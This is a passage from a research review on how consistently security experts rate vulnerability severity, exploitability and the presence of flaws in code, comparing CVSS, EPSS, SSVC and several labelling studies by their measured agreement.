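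In the banking apps, the same change crosses a boundary. The NVD rates Attack Vector as Network, Attack Complexity as High, Privileges Required and User Interaction as None, and Scope as Unchanged. It rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as High and on availability as None.

| Attack Vector | Acrobat | Banking apps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.8, high | 7.4, high |
| Adjacent | 8.0, high | 6.8, medium |
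| Local | 7.8, high | 6.7, medium |

Only four raters chose Local for the banking apps, but 29 chose Adjacent, reasoning that an attacker who intercepts a connection is usually on the same local network as the victim. Choosing Adjacent also lowers the score from high to medium. Finn's coefficient was still fairly high, at 0.75, because Network and Adjacent are next to each other on the scale, so the coefficient counts the disagreement as small. But the choice between them affects how soon a company that fixes high-severity flaws first would fix this one.

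Scope can have a larger effect. Changing only the Scope answer for the SQL injection from Unchanged to Changed raises the score from 7.2 to 9.1, and the rating from high to critical, because a separate formula applies. About a third of the raters chose Changed.

The formula itself contributes much less to the problem. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS to judge the relative severity of 66 vectors, which together cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The researchers merged the judgements by a voting procedure and compared the result with the official scores. On average, the official scores were 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that fitted the merged judgements, and the largest gap was 0.40. The formula therefore reproduces the experts' collective view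 to within a fraction of a point, while one disputed answer can move a score by one or two points. This doesn't show that the twelve agreed with one another, because the voting had already settled their differences.

### The same raters nine months later

Fifty-nine of the participants took a second survey in the autumn of 2021. They scored two flaws they had rated in the first survey and two new ones that served as distractors. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% gave the repeated flaws a different severity the second time.

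This figure appears to count everyone who changed the band of at least one of their two repeated flaws, which would be 40 of the 59 participants. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. If each rating had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one, so the inconsistency seems to have been widespread and not confined to a few careless participants.

Setting these results beside the first survey gives an idea of how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people:

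| Flaw | Same band as own earlier rating | Same band as another rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 19 of 32 (59%) | 36% |
| Banner disclosure | 21 of 32 (66%) | 51% |
| Acrobat | 15 of 27 (56%) | 50% |
| Missing HttpOnly | 12 of 27 (44%) | 32% |
| All four | 67 of 118 (57%) | 42% |

Raters agreed with their own earlier answers only slightly more often than with other raters' answers. If lasting differences in strictness or interpretation caused most of the disagreement, raters would have repeated their own answers far more reliably. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like occasion noise, where the same person judges the same thing differently at different times. In the RiskyPy labels, most of it looked like a difference in strictness.

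Participants moved 27 ratings up and 24 down, so they had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Some may have read FIRST's guidance in the meantime and corrected a misunderstanding. The 59 participants were also volunteers, who may differ from the rest. Even so, a rater's severity band is weak evidence of the band the same rater would choose a year later.

### Whether experience helps

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared three groups: 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3 before. After the same introductory seminar, all 73 had 90 minutes to rate 30 vulnerabilities from their public descriptions. The researchers compared these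 ratings with the scores of FIRST's own working group. They left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about how to score it.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives error rates for each group. On Attack Complexity, which has two possible answers, the untrained students were wrong 47% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Security students and professionals were each wrong 35% of the time. Both trained groups also did clearly better than the untrained students on the three impact questions. Professionals clearly outperformed security students only on User Interaction, with an error rate of 28% against 45%.

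Most wrong answers were only one step from the correct one, and Allodi and colleagues considered the resulting severity scores only marginally off. The test was also harder than real work, because analysts can normally look beyond a public description. But Attack Complexity has only two possible answers, so a one-step error means choosing the opposite one, and people with security knowledge still got it wrong about a third of the time.

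The type of experience also mattered. Among the 13 professionals who described their background, each additional year in security lowered the odds of a mistake by 14% for User Interaction and 20% for Privileges Required. Knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds of a mistake on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity, where years of work made no clear difference. These estimates are rough because they come from only 13 people, but they suggest that years of professional experience are not enough to identify a good rater. Self-reported confidence was not much better as a guide, since across all participants, confident ratings contained clearly fewer errors only on confidentiality and integrity.

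Wunder and colleagues found no effect on performance from years of using CVSS, self-rated knowledge of its documentation, or FIRST's training course, though only about a dozen participants had taken the course. Participants did better if they consulted the documentation while scoring or knew its guidance on particular cases. Together, these factors explained just 12% of the variation in performance. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with CVSS than with the people who use it.

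This conflicts with Allodi and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. Their clearest result is a difference between people with and without security knowledge, whereas everyone in Wunder and colleagues' survey already scored vulnerabilities. Wunder and colleagues also measured performance on a handful of contested answers, where being right largely means knowing FIRST's convention. Ten years of practice won't teach someone a convention that their colleagues don't follow either. The low 12% doesn't prove that the metrics are at fault, because random variation in each person's answers would also keep it low. The evidence that Scope is at fault is stronger, because similar shares of raters gave the same answer for very different flaws.

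At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, more experienced bug reporters seem to agree less often with the security team about severity. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, collected 2,455 reports of vulnerabilities in Firefox. They compared the severity in the original bug report, which the reporter nearly always chose, with the severity that Mozilla's security team later published. The reporter's rating was lower in 74% of cases. Reporters with older accounts, more submitted patches and more verified bugs were more likely to differ from the security team.

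"Experience" here means experience with Mozilla's bug tracker, not with security. The tracker's severity scale covers bugs of every kind. A "normal" bug on this scale blocks non-critical functionality and has a workaround, which can fairly describe a crash even if an attacker could use it to take control of the computer. Experienced reporters may have applied the scale as its designers intended and still disagreed with the security team, which was rating something different. Croft and colleagues suggest instead that experienced reporters may have been busier, less cautious or short of security knowledge. The data can't separate these explanations, so the study is poor evidence that experienced security raters are worse, but better evidence that developers' severity ratings can't stand in for security ratings. The mismatch also mattered in practice, because reports whose severity differed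 from the security team's tended to receive a lower priority.

### Disagreement inside the databases

Croft and colleagues also compared Mozilla's advisories with the NVD, two sources that both employ security specialists. Mozilla rated 1,092 of the 2,455 reports (44%) as more severe than the NVD did. The two sources also ordered the flaws differently, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order, so a difference in strictness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In one set of ten flaws that Mozilla fixed together, Mozilla put two in its most severe group that the NVD put in its least severe.

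The sources use different information and different scales. Mozilla's team knows the code and asks what an attacker could do to people who are browsing normally. NVD analysts score products of every kind, often from a brief description. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat told CyberScoop that the NVD had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 issues a year and that, with limited knowledge, they assumed the worst case as a precaution. This caution can't explain the Firefox results, in which the NVD was often the more lenient source, though Allor may be right in general.

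The NVD is also sometimes inconsistent with itself. Eight flaws in the Firefox data appeared under more than one CVE, and for five of them the NVD's scores differed. One bug report led to both CVE-2016-1953, rated medium, and CVE-2016-2805, rated critical. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Part of the difference in scores could also be legitimate, because Mozilla announced many of these flaws in batches, and two entries that share a bug may cover different sets of other bugs.

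Different flaws can also get the same score, as two of the flaws that Wunder and colleagues chose show. The NVD gave the router without the HttpOnly setting the same eight answers, and so the same 6.1, as the reflected scripting flaw. The scripting flaw makes an attack possible, while the missing setting removes a second line of defence that matters only if such a flaw exists.

What a severity model can learn therefore depends on the source of its data. Croft and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict severity from each source's descriptions and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the NVD's descriptions, a classifier scored 0.22 on the NVD's own ratings but only 0.09 on Mozilla's ratings of the same flaws. Mozilla's descriptions also predicted the NVD's ratings (0.23) better than Mozilla's own (0.16). This suggests that the NVD's ratings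 are more regular and therefore easier to learn, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Why eight raters nearly always agreed

In the payment-protocol study by Aviv and colleagues, pairs of raters reached the same severity band 92.3% of the time, much more often than in the study by Wunder and colleagues, where the comparable average for eight flaws was 41%. The studies differ mainly in calibration, how the bands were calculated, the mix of cases and the amount of context.

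Each of the eight raters, four from universities and four from industry, completed two practice examples, which the researchers excluded from the results, and then rated 15 of the study's 25 threats. Such calibration probably helps. In *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), 389 people recruited through crowdsourcing sites got significantly better at scoring vulnerabilities as they learned from earlier tasks. Some of them used a tool that highlighted relevant keywords, but it didn't consistently make them more accurate. However, Allodi and colleagues' participants had all attended a seminar, and the professionals among them still got Attack Complexity wrong 35% of the time. Two examples seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of fifty percentage points, and Aviv and colleagues had no uncalibrated group for comparison.

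Coarse bands can't be the explanation by themselves, because both studies used the same bands. The difference lies in how Aviv and colleagues arrived at them. Raters answered the 11 questions of CVSS version 4.0, then judged ten further factors, such as the agent's autonomy and its use of tools. Each factor counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the sum gave a second score out of ten. The researchers calculated the final score themselves:

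Final score = 0.97 × (CVSS score + second score) / 2

A one-point disagreement about CVSS thus moves the final score by less than half a point. In the dispute over Scope in the SQL injection, the two answers gave CVSS scores of 7.2 (high) and 9.1 (critical). If both raters also gave a second score of 5, their final scores would be 5.9 and 6.8, both medium. The disputes over Acrobat and the banking apps would also end up in the medium band. Readers who saw only the published band could not tell that the raters still disagreed as much as before.

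The averaging also pushes threats towards the middle of the scale. A threat could be critical only if its two scores averaged more than about 9.2, and just 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached even the high band. When ratings are concentrated in a few bands, raters agree more often by chance. Aviv and colleagues don't report how the 25 rated threats were distributed, though they deliberately included some close to the boundary of the high band, which should have made agreement harder. If we assume that all ratings fell in two neighbouring bands, the reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.802 implies that roughly three quarters were in one of them. Raters who guessed at those rates would agree about 61% of the time, so the skew would then account for a good part of the 92.3% agreement, but not all of it.

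The raters also had much more information. Each threat description specified the attacker, their access, the exposed part of the system and the attacker's goal. The rubric then tied each goal to a type of impact, so that an unauthorised payment, for instance, always counted as a loss of integrity. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey had only a few sentences and their own habits to guide them. Settling such points in advance removes the kind of disagreement that arose over Acrobat and stored scripting, but the raters' agreement then shows only that they can follow the rubric, not that the rubric is right.

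Averaging and the detailed rubric probably explain most of the high agreement, with calibration and skew adding to it. Agreement on each of the 21 answers would show how much averaging contributed, but Aviv and colleagues report agreement only for the final bands.

For the same reason, their results can't show whether CVSS 4.0 is more consistent than 3.1. The new version addresses two of the weakest questions. It replaces Scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It also splits required user interaction into passive, such as visiting a page, and active, such as dismissing a warning. Stored cross-site scripting should be easier to classify under these rules. But version 4.0 keeps the same four values for Attack Vector, so raters can still disagree about whether a PDF sent by email is a network or local attack.

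## How far experts agree on exploitability

Four of the eight CVSS questions concern how an attack would work, and experts often answer them differently. Experts also disagree about exploitability outside CVSS, partly because they use the word "exploitable" for three different claims:

- An exploit is possible in principle.
- A working exploit exists under stated conditions, such as a particular version of the software with its usual protections switched on.
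- Attackers will use the flaw against real targets.

Different claims about exploitability need different tests. A working exploit proves that a flaw can be exploited, but failed attempts don't prove that it can't be, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. It is easier to test whether an exploit works under stated conditions, because someone can recreate them and run it. A prediction that attackers will exploit a flaw needs a deadline and a way to detect attacks. If the prediction is a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was accurate, because attackers will exploit some flaws that had only a 5% chance of being exploited.

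### One week of disagreement about PHP

In October 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether they had been a real emergency.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), published the day after the patches, dated the first exploitation to 17 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack despite millions of attempts. Both reports can be true, because the early exploitation Arghire described consisted of attempts.

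*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) includes interviews with experts who were answering different questions. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel said some companies used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by sophisticated groups, while others counted mass attempts with exploits that worked only in a lab. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, called many of the public exploits nonfunctional. The main obstacle was a protection that places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, but McIntyre's team had found a way around it.

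That week, an expert could correctly say that PHP2Shell was exploitable, that the public exploits did not work on ordinary servers, or that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. If a dataset recorded these answers in one column, they would look like disagreement. Some of the confusion did come from error, though. Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

### What the scoring systems measure

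Several scoring systems cover exploitability, and they ask different questions:

| System | What it claims to measure | Result | When the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS exploitability metrics | How easy an attack is and what it requires | A number up to about 4 | Rarely |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | 0 to 1 | Daily |
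| Microsoft Exploitability Index | How likely exploitation is when Microsoft releases the patch | Four ratings, from "exploitation unlikely" to "exploitation detected" | In the first month only |
| The "Exploitation" question in SSVC | What evidence of exploits or attacks already exists | None, Public PoC or Active | When new evidence appears |

The CVSS metrics describe the attack itself, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will build an exploit. In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues checked which flaws had a functional exploit within a year of disclosure. Whatever threshold they set on the CVSS version 3 exploitability score, at most 19% of the flaws above it had one. For Microsoft's index, tested on 1,100 flaws, the highest figure was 45%. Both figures may be too low because Suciu and colleagues could count only exploits that left public evidence.

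One flaw in Internet Explorer received a CVSS exploitability score of 1.6, lower than 91% of vulnerabilities, yet attackers used it. The formula gives 1.6, for example, to an attack over the network that has high complexity and requires the victim to do something. Such ratings can be accurate and still mislead, because once somebody has published an explanation of a difficult attack, criminals can package it in a kit that makes it easy to repeat, as they did with this flaw.

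EPSS comes from FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, and uses a machine-learning model to make its predictions. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 improved on the previous one by 23%. Some of EPSS's creators work at Empirical Security, so they are assessing their own work.

Microsoft's ratings come from experts, but their meaning has shifted. *Predicting the future* (2008) introduced the exploitability index as a forecast of whether functioning exploit code would appear. Microsoft now considers how hard an exploit is to build and how reliably it would work, along with current trends in attacks. Its definition of "exploitation less likely" covers flaws that are hard to exploit and of a type attackers have not recently favoured, but leaves unclear how to rate flaws of that type that are easy to exploit. If a flaw affects several products or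 versions, the rating reflects the one at greatest risk, so it may be too high for the others.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree that recommends how urgently to deal with a flaw. One of its questions is about exploitation. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the answer doesn't predict attacks or measure how hard an exploit would be to build, so "None" means only that analysts have found no evidence. "Public PoC" normally means somebody has published a proof of concept, but the definition from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, also covers flaws with a well-known method of exploitation.

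### Four scores for the same 600 flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, with scores from Microsoft; EPSS, with scores from 9 July 2024; SSVC, with ratings from a team with two years' experience of scoring vulnerabilities; and a neural-network score that two of the researchers had developed. The paper calls this last score the Exploitability Index, but it is not Microsoft's index of the same name. EPSS had scored only 458 of the vulnerabilities, so comparisons of all four systems used those.

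Agreement between pairs of systems was close to zero, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.01 to 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in all four systems' top 100. Random lists would probably have shared a few too, because ties made some lists much longer than 100. In CVSS, for example, 198 flaws tied for the top 20 places.

The kappas exaggerate the disagreement between the scoring systems. Koscinski and colleagues calculated them after dividing each scale into equal bins, four for comparisons with SSVC and ten for the others. CVSS gave more than half of the flaws at least 7 out of 10, while EPSS gave most of them far lower scores. The two could have ranked every flaw in the same order and still almost never have put one in the same bin, which would leave kappa near zero. Correlations between rankings avoid this problem, and CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with EPSS. The rankings still differed,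 but a severity score and a probability shouldn't produce the same ranking.

Koscinski and colleagues then checked which of the 600 flaws attackers had used, and found 13 in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores of at least 7. EPSS gave nine a probability below 10% and one a probability above 70%, and had not scored the other three. This is weak evidence for CVSS, because a system that gives high scores to more than half of all flaws will catch most of the exploited ones. SSVC can't be compared fairly on this test, because its raters looked up the same catalogue to answer the Exploitation question.

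A larger test covered all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue. EPSS had given only 19.9% of them a probability of 50% or more in any monthly reading before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no EPSS score by then. The missing scores are a weakness, but 50% is a high threshold. Only 2.2% of the Microsoft flaws were in the catalogue, so even a 10% forecast would have been a strong warning. The test also did not count false alarms, so it cannot show whether a lower threshold would have been useful.

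EPSS and the KEV catalogue also define exploitation differently. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation activity for about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, roughly ten times as many as the catalogue contained. Many flaws that count as exploited in EPSS's data would therefore count as unexploited in a dataset built from the catalogue.

### Six experts and an automated score

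The best way to measure expert agreement on exploitability would be to have several experts judge the same flaws independently. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score vulnerability reports, found no benchmark that records disagreement among experts. It adds that, when a model is 50% accurate, researchers therefore can't tell how many of its wrong answers reflect the model's own failings and how many reflect disagreement that no model could remove.

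Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) came close to such a study in *AEAS*. In their system, also called AEAS, a language model reads public exploit code and its documentation, then scores how usable the exploits are. Six security professionals who had not helped develop the system each reviewed 25 vulnerabilities. They saw each vulnerability's AEAS, EPSS and CVSS scores without the systems' names, and marked each score as matching their own view, too high or too low.

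| System | Match | Overrated | Underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEAS | 137 (91.3%) | 9 | 4 |
| CVSS | 80 (53.3%) | 69 | 1 |
| EPSS | 68 (45.3%) | 80 | 2 |

When the experts thought AEAS had overrated a flaw, they usually accepted its technical analysis but considered the consequences less serious. Two of these flaws, for instance, only allowed denial of service. They thought AEAS had underrated other flaws because it had failed to download mature exploits that they knew about.

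The 91.3% does not show that experts agree with one another, because each of the six experts reviewed a different 25 of the 150 vulnerabilities. They also saw the scores before answering, which may have biased their answers towards those scores. Penetration testers who worked with the researchers had supplied the weights for AEAS's formula, and the experts, who came from a collaborating institution, may have shared those testers' priorities.

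The experts in Shen and colleagues' study thought EPSS scored more than half of the flaws too high, while Koscinski and colleagues criticised it for scoring exploited flaws too low. The two teams used different samples and asked different questions. Shen and colleagues rescaled EPSS's probabilities and presented them as severity scores, whereas Koscinski and colleagues compared the probabilities with known attacks.

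Shen and colleagues also tested 611 public exploits for 64 vulnerabilities, with one evaluator running them in a test environment. Of these exploits, 314 (51.4%) worked fully, and another 115 could only confirm that the flaw was present. For 17 of the 64 vulnerabilities (about a quarter), none of the exploits worked fully, so an analyst who assumed that a published exploit was a working one would have been wrong about those vulnerabilities.

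### When an exploit proved the sceptics wrong

In 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, disclosed a bug in glibc, a basic code library that most Linux programs use. The bug wrote a single zero byte past the end of a block of memory. Sceptics thought glibc's safeguards would prevent anyone from exploiting such a small error. According to a post on an Openwall mailing list (2014), people had "largely dismissed" the issue and downgraded its severity, and there had been little progress on a fix.

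Ormandy's colleagues first showed that an attack worked in a practice program. One of them, Chris Evans (2014), then attacked a real program and gained full control of the computer from an ordinary user's account. The exploit failed about one time in eight, but an attacker could run it again. Evans wrote that the main point was to stop the industry "quibbling about whether a given bug might be exploitable or not".

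The sceptics were wrong that nobody could exploit the bug, but Evans had proved this only under favourable conditions. He chose a 32-bit version of the Fedora operating system because it gave him more options. In a later blog post, *Further hardening glibc malloc* (2017), he noted that this choice also made one of the usual protections easier to handle. On another system, Ubuntu, the length of a file path happened to make the bug harmless in the program he attacked. The labels "exploitable on 32-bit Fedora" and "not exploitable this way on Ubuntu" could both have been correct.

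Evans describes a long history of such mistaken dismissals. His case can't show how common they are, because failed attempts to write an exploit rarely become well known. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides some broader evidence. Zou and colleagues examined more than a thousand bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an automated testing service had reported with seemingly minor effects. The service stops a test at the first error, so it can miss worse effects that would follow. Zou and colleagues found that 183 of the bugs, more than 15%, could have serious effects, such as letting an attacker overwrite memory.

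No expert had assigned the original labels, and Zou and colleagues did not build complete exploits, so 15% is not an error rate for experts. But underestimating a bug can delay a fix from reaching users. Developers fixed another kernel bug within 52 days of a report from the same testing service, but the fix took more than a year to reach Android phones because people did not understand how dangerous the bug was. Google recognised the danger only after attackers had begun to use the bug.

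### When exploitation is possible but impractical

Experts can also overestimate the threat from a flaw because they know it is exploitable. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, security researcher Shah (2026) accuses the industry of doing this with several flaws that AI helped find, including PHP2Shell. Shah agrees that these flaws are exploitable and need patches, but objects to treating them as emergencies. He proposes that experts first ask how likely mass compromise is and how easy the attack is. A flaw that takes one or two requests to exploit is more urgent than one that takes 100 gigabytes of traffic and some luck.

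The evidence on PHP2Shell partly supports Shah. Earlier reports said that no attacks had worked. But in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, published about a week after the patches, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria said that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attackers. He had seen no evidence of real breaches, though he thought that two security firms had unreleased working exploits. The absence of mass attacks doesn't prove that the alarm was unnecessary, since the alarm may have led organisations to patch in time.

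Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI tools find. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who reports confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities (1.3%) in data for the first half of 2026. The rate for all vulnerabilities is about the same. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

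So an expert who predicts that attackers will ignore a newly found flaw will usually be right, whether or not AI found it. But 1.3% is a minimum. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 80 days, so many flaws published in the spring had not had time to show up in the count. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the other 1,047 flaws a capable attacker could exploit.

### Why "not exploited" is a weak label

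A confirmed attack is strong evidence that a flaw is exploitable, but the absence of one has many possible explanations. Attackers may have had easier targets, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Defenders may also have acted on a correct warning, which would then look like a false alarm. After the first month of its index, Microsoft's *One Month Analysis* suggested that the ratings might have led customers to patch faster and so made the flaws less attractive to attackers.

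The size of the problem depends on how many flaws are exploitable. Suppose capable attackers could exploit 180 of the 600 Microsoft flaws, or 30%. The KEV catalogue lists 13 of the 600. If a developer labelled the other 587 "not exploitable", 167 of those labels, or 28%, would be wrong. An expert who correctly identified all 180 exploitable flaws would appear to have raised 167 false alarms.

These errors are unevenly spread. Suciu and colleagues examined 12 sources of evidence about exploits and found that each covered some products or types of flaw more than others. A security company that doesn't protect Linux, for example, won't record attacks on it. A model trained on that company's data could learn that Linux flaws aren't exploited, and adding more data from the same source would reinforce the mistake.

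Shen and colleagues make a similar assumption in AEAS. They give a low score to any vulnerability without a public exploit because they take the absence of one as a sign that the vulnerability is hard to exploit. This may be reasonable for choosing among exploits that are ready to use, but the same rule would have labeled the glibc bug as safe until Project Zero published its code, even if the label was meant to show whether a bug can be exploited at all. It would be safer to record such cases as "no known exploit" and leave exploitability unknown.

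### How exploitability labels go out of date

A label of "no known exploit" also needs a date. CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their answers to SSVC's Exploitation question, and CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* calls the value "mutable" because new evidence can appear at any time. New evidence, such as a published proof-of-concept, can also cause attacks. Suciu and colleagues describe a Windows flaw that attackers began to exploit within two days of a proof-of-concept's publication.

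Information that appears after disclosure can greatly improve predictions of exploitability. Suciu and colleagues built a model that uses later write-ups and proof-of-concept code as well as the original description. A month after disclosure, 86% of the flaws it flagged had functional exploits, compared with 49% for the best existing method. An expert who rated the same flaws on the first day would have had much less information.

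Published exploitability ratings are not always updated when attackers find new methods. Microsoft will correct a rating during the first month but not later, because by then most customers have decided which patches to install first. A developer who downloads the ratings years later as training labels will therefore get Microsoft's early opinion, even if attackers have since found an easier way to exploit the flaw.

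A claim that an exploit works on a particular version with particular settings remains true there, but a claim that nobody can exploit a flaw becomes false once someone does. Better tools make that more likely. Within days of the PHP2Shell patches, for example, VulnCheck's technique weakened the main argument for calling those flaws impractical to exploit.

A forecast is different because it applies only to a fixed period. An attack in June does not make an EPSS score of 2% from January wrong. The glibc sceptics, by contrast, were wrong from the start, because the bug was exploitable before anyone proved it. Reports of attacks also depend on the date. An expert could consistently have said on 22 October that no PHP2Shell attack had succeeded, and a week later that one had. A test of whether experts repeat their own answers would count this change as noise unless the answers were dated.

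## How far experts agree on whether code is vulnerable

Experts can be expected to disagree somewhat about severity and exploitability, because both depend partly on circumstances outside the code. They sometimes also disagree about whether the code contains a vulnerability at all, which sounds like a simpler question and is the one most training labels are meant to answer. Measured agreement on questions of this kind ranges from a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, for the two RiskyPy annotators, to complete agreement.

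Agreement was highest in studies that left the raters little to decide. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) tested tools that read a function and describe possible flaws in it. Every function had a known vulnerability. Two PhD students in security judged whether 50 of these descriptions matched the public record of the known flaw. They agreed on all 50, but they did not have to find a flaw themselves. Most of the answers were probably also easy. The tools produced 912 descriptions and identified a known flaw 122 times, so a random 50 would contain about seven matches. Two people answering at random, with "match" and "no match" in those proportions, would agree 77% of the time.

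For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) asked 25 people to solve two programming problems in C. One of the authors and a PhD student then checked each solution for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for one problem and 12 for the other. Their kappa was 0.962. Working solutions contained about a third of the listed weaknesses on average, so rare labels don't explain the high agreement. At that rate, the kappa implies that the raters differed on only about 2% of their judgements. But the programs were short, and the raters counted only the weaknesses on the list.

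In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three experts with an average of 7.3 years in software security labelled 300 snippets of model-written code as secure or insecure. They used a rubric that covered input validation, error handling, cryptography and authentication. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.791, but it fell to 0.612 when they judged the quality of the security reasoning.

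Agreement was lower still in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024). Two of its authors, with three and five years in software security, read 300 functions that public datasets label as vulnerable and judged whether each was the source of the flaw that a patch had fixed. They agreed on 82% of the functions, with a kappa of 0.64.

The lowest figures apart from RiskyPy come from a different task, grading models' answers to security questions. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025), two authors graded the answers from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.41 for answers to course questions and 0.42 for answers about vulnerable code. The scale probably lowered both figures. Siddiq and colleagues mention no weighting, and without it a 4 against a 5 counts as a full disagreement. Most models averaged around 4 or higher,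 so the graders were often choosing between neighbouring grades. For identifying a flaw, the rubric gave a 4 for an accurate description with the right CWE number and a 5 for a "comprehensive" one that might also mention other weaknesses.

| Study | What the raters decided | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Böhme | Whether a description matches a known flaw | 2 PhD students in security | 50 descriptions | 100% |
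| Asare and colleagues | Whether each listed weakness is present | 1 author, 1 PhD student | Solutions from 25 people | κ = 0.96 |
| Lee and colleagues | Secure or insecure, with a rubric | 3 security experts | 300 snippets | Fleiss' κ = 0.79 |
| Risse and colleagues | Whether a function caused a patched flaw | 2 security researchers | 300 functions | κ = 0.64 |
| Siddiq and colleagues | A grade from 1 to 5 for a model's answer | 2 authors | 237 and 365 answers | κ = 0.41 and 0.42 |
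| Lunghi and colleagues (RiskyPy) | Secure or insecure in the context of the task | 2 software engineers | 50 programs | κ = 0.36 |

Agreement tends to be higher when the question is narrower. Experience explains the order less well, since PhD students took part in the two studies with the highest agreement and the experts with 7.3 years of experience came third. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their code, statistics and share of insecure items. None of the six studies tested the effect directly by giving the same raters the same code twice, once with a narrow question and once with a broad one.

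Experts may also agree more on some types of flaw than on others. Lee and colleagues report 94.2% agreement on injection flaws but 81.6% on authentication and 78.1% on path traversal, in which an attacker alters a file path to reach forbidden files. These rates come from comparing the experts with three static analyzers, so they probably don't measure agreement among the experts. Lee and colleagues explain the differences by saying that injection flaws have a recognisable form, while the other two types depend more on the surrounding application. That explanation would apply to people as well.

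### A function that fails only with zero splits

A real example shows how much can depend on the surroundings. CVE-2021-29599 is a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The affected function prepares to cut a block of numbers into equal parts. The code that calls the function tells it how many parts to make, in a value named `num_splits`. The function first checks that the block will divide evenly:

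`input_size % num_splits == 0`

The percent sign means "the remainder after dividing by". If `num_splits` is 0, the computer has to divide by zero and the program crashes.

A reviewer who sees only this function can tell that it doesn't rule out a zero, but can't tell whether the calling code does. As with the digit check in the invoice application, the right label depends on code elsewhere, so even a skilled and careful reviewer couldn't determine it from the function alone.

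### How often the function alone is enough

Most research on vulnerability detectors assumes such cases are rare. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% asked a model to judge a single function. To test the assumption, they took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets: BigVul and Devign, the two most widely used, and the newer DiverseVul.

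The two researchers worked independently. For each function, they opened the patch, read the CVE report if there was one, and had 15 minutes to reach a decision and explain it. They settled disagreements by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours, or at least half an hour per function on average. They confirmed 151 of the 300 functions as vulnerable.

They then found that a reader could not have recognised any of the 151 vulnerabilities from the function alone. In about nine in ten cases, the reader would also have needed to know how another function behaved or what value the caller passed in. The rest depended on type definitions, global settings or the user's system.

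Functions labelled secure were only slightly easier to classify. The researchers took 30 from each dataset and tried to imagine a program in which each one would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. Across both groups, 233 of 241 functions (97%) could not be classified with certainty in isolation.

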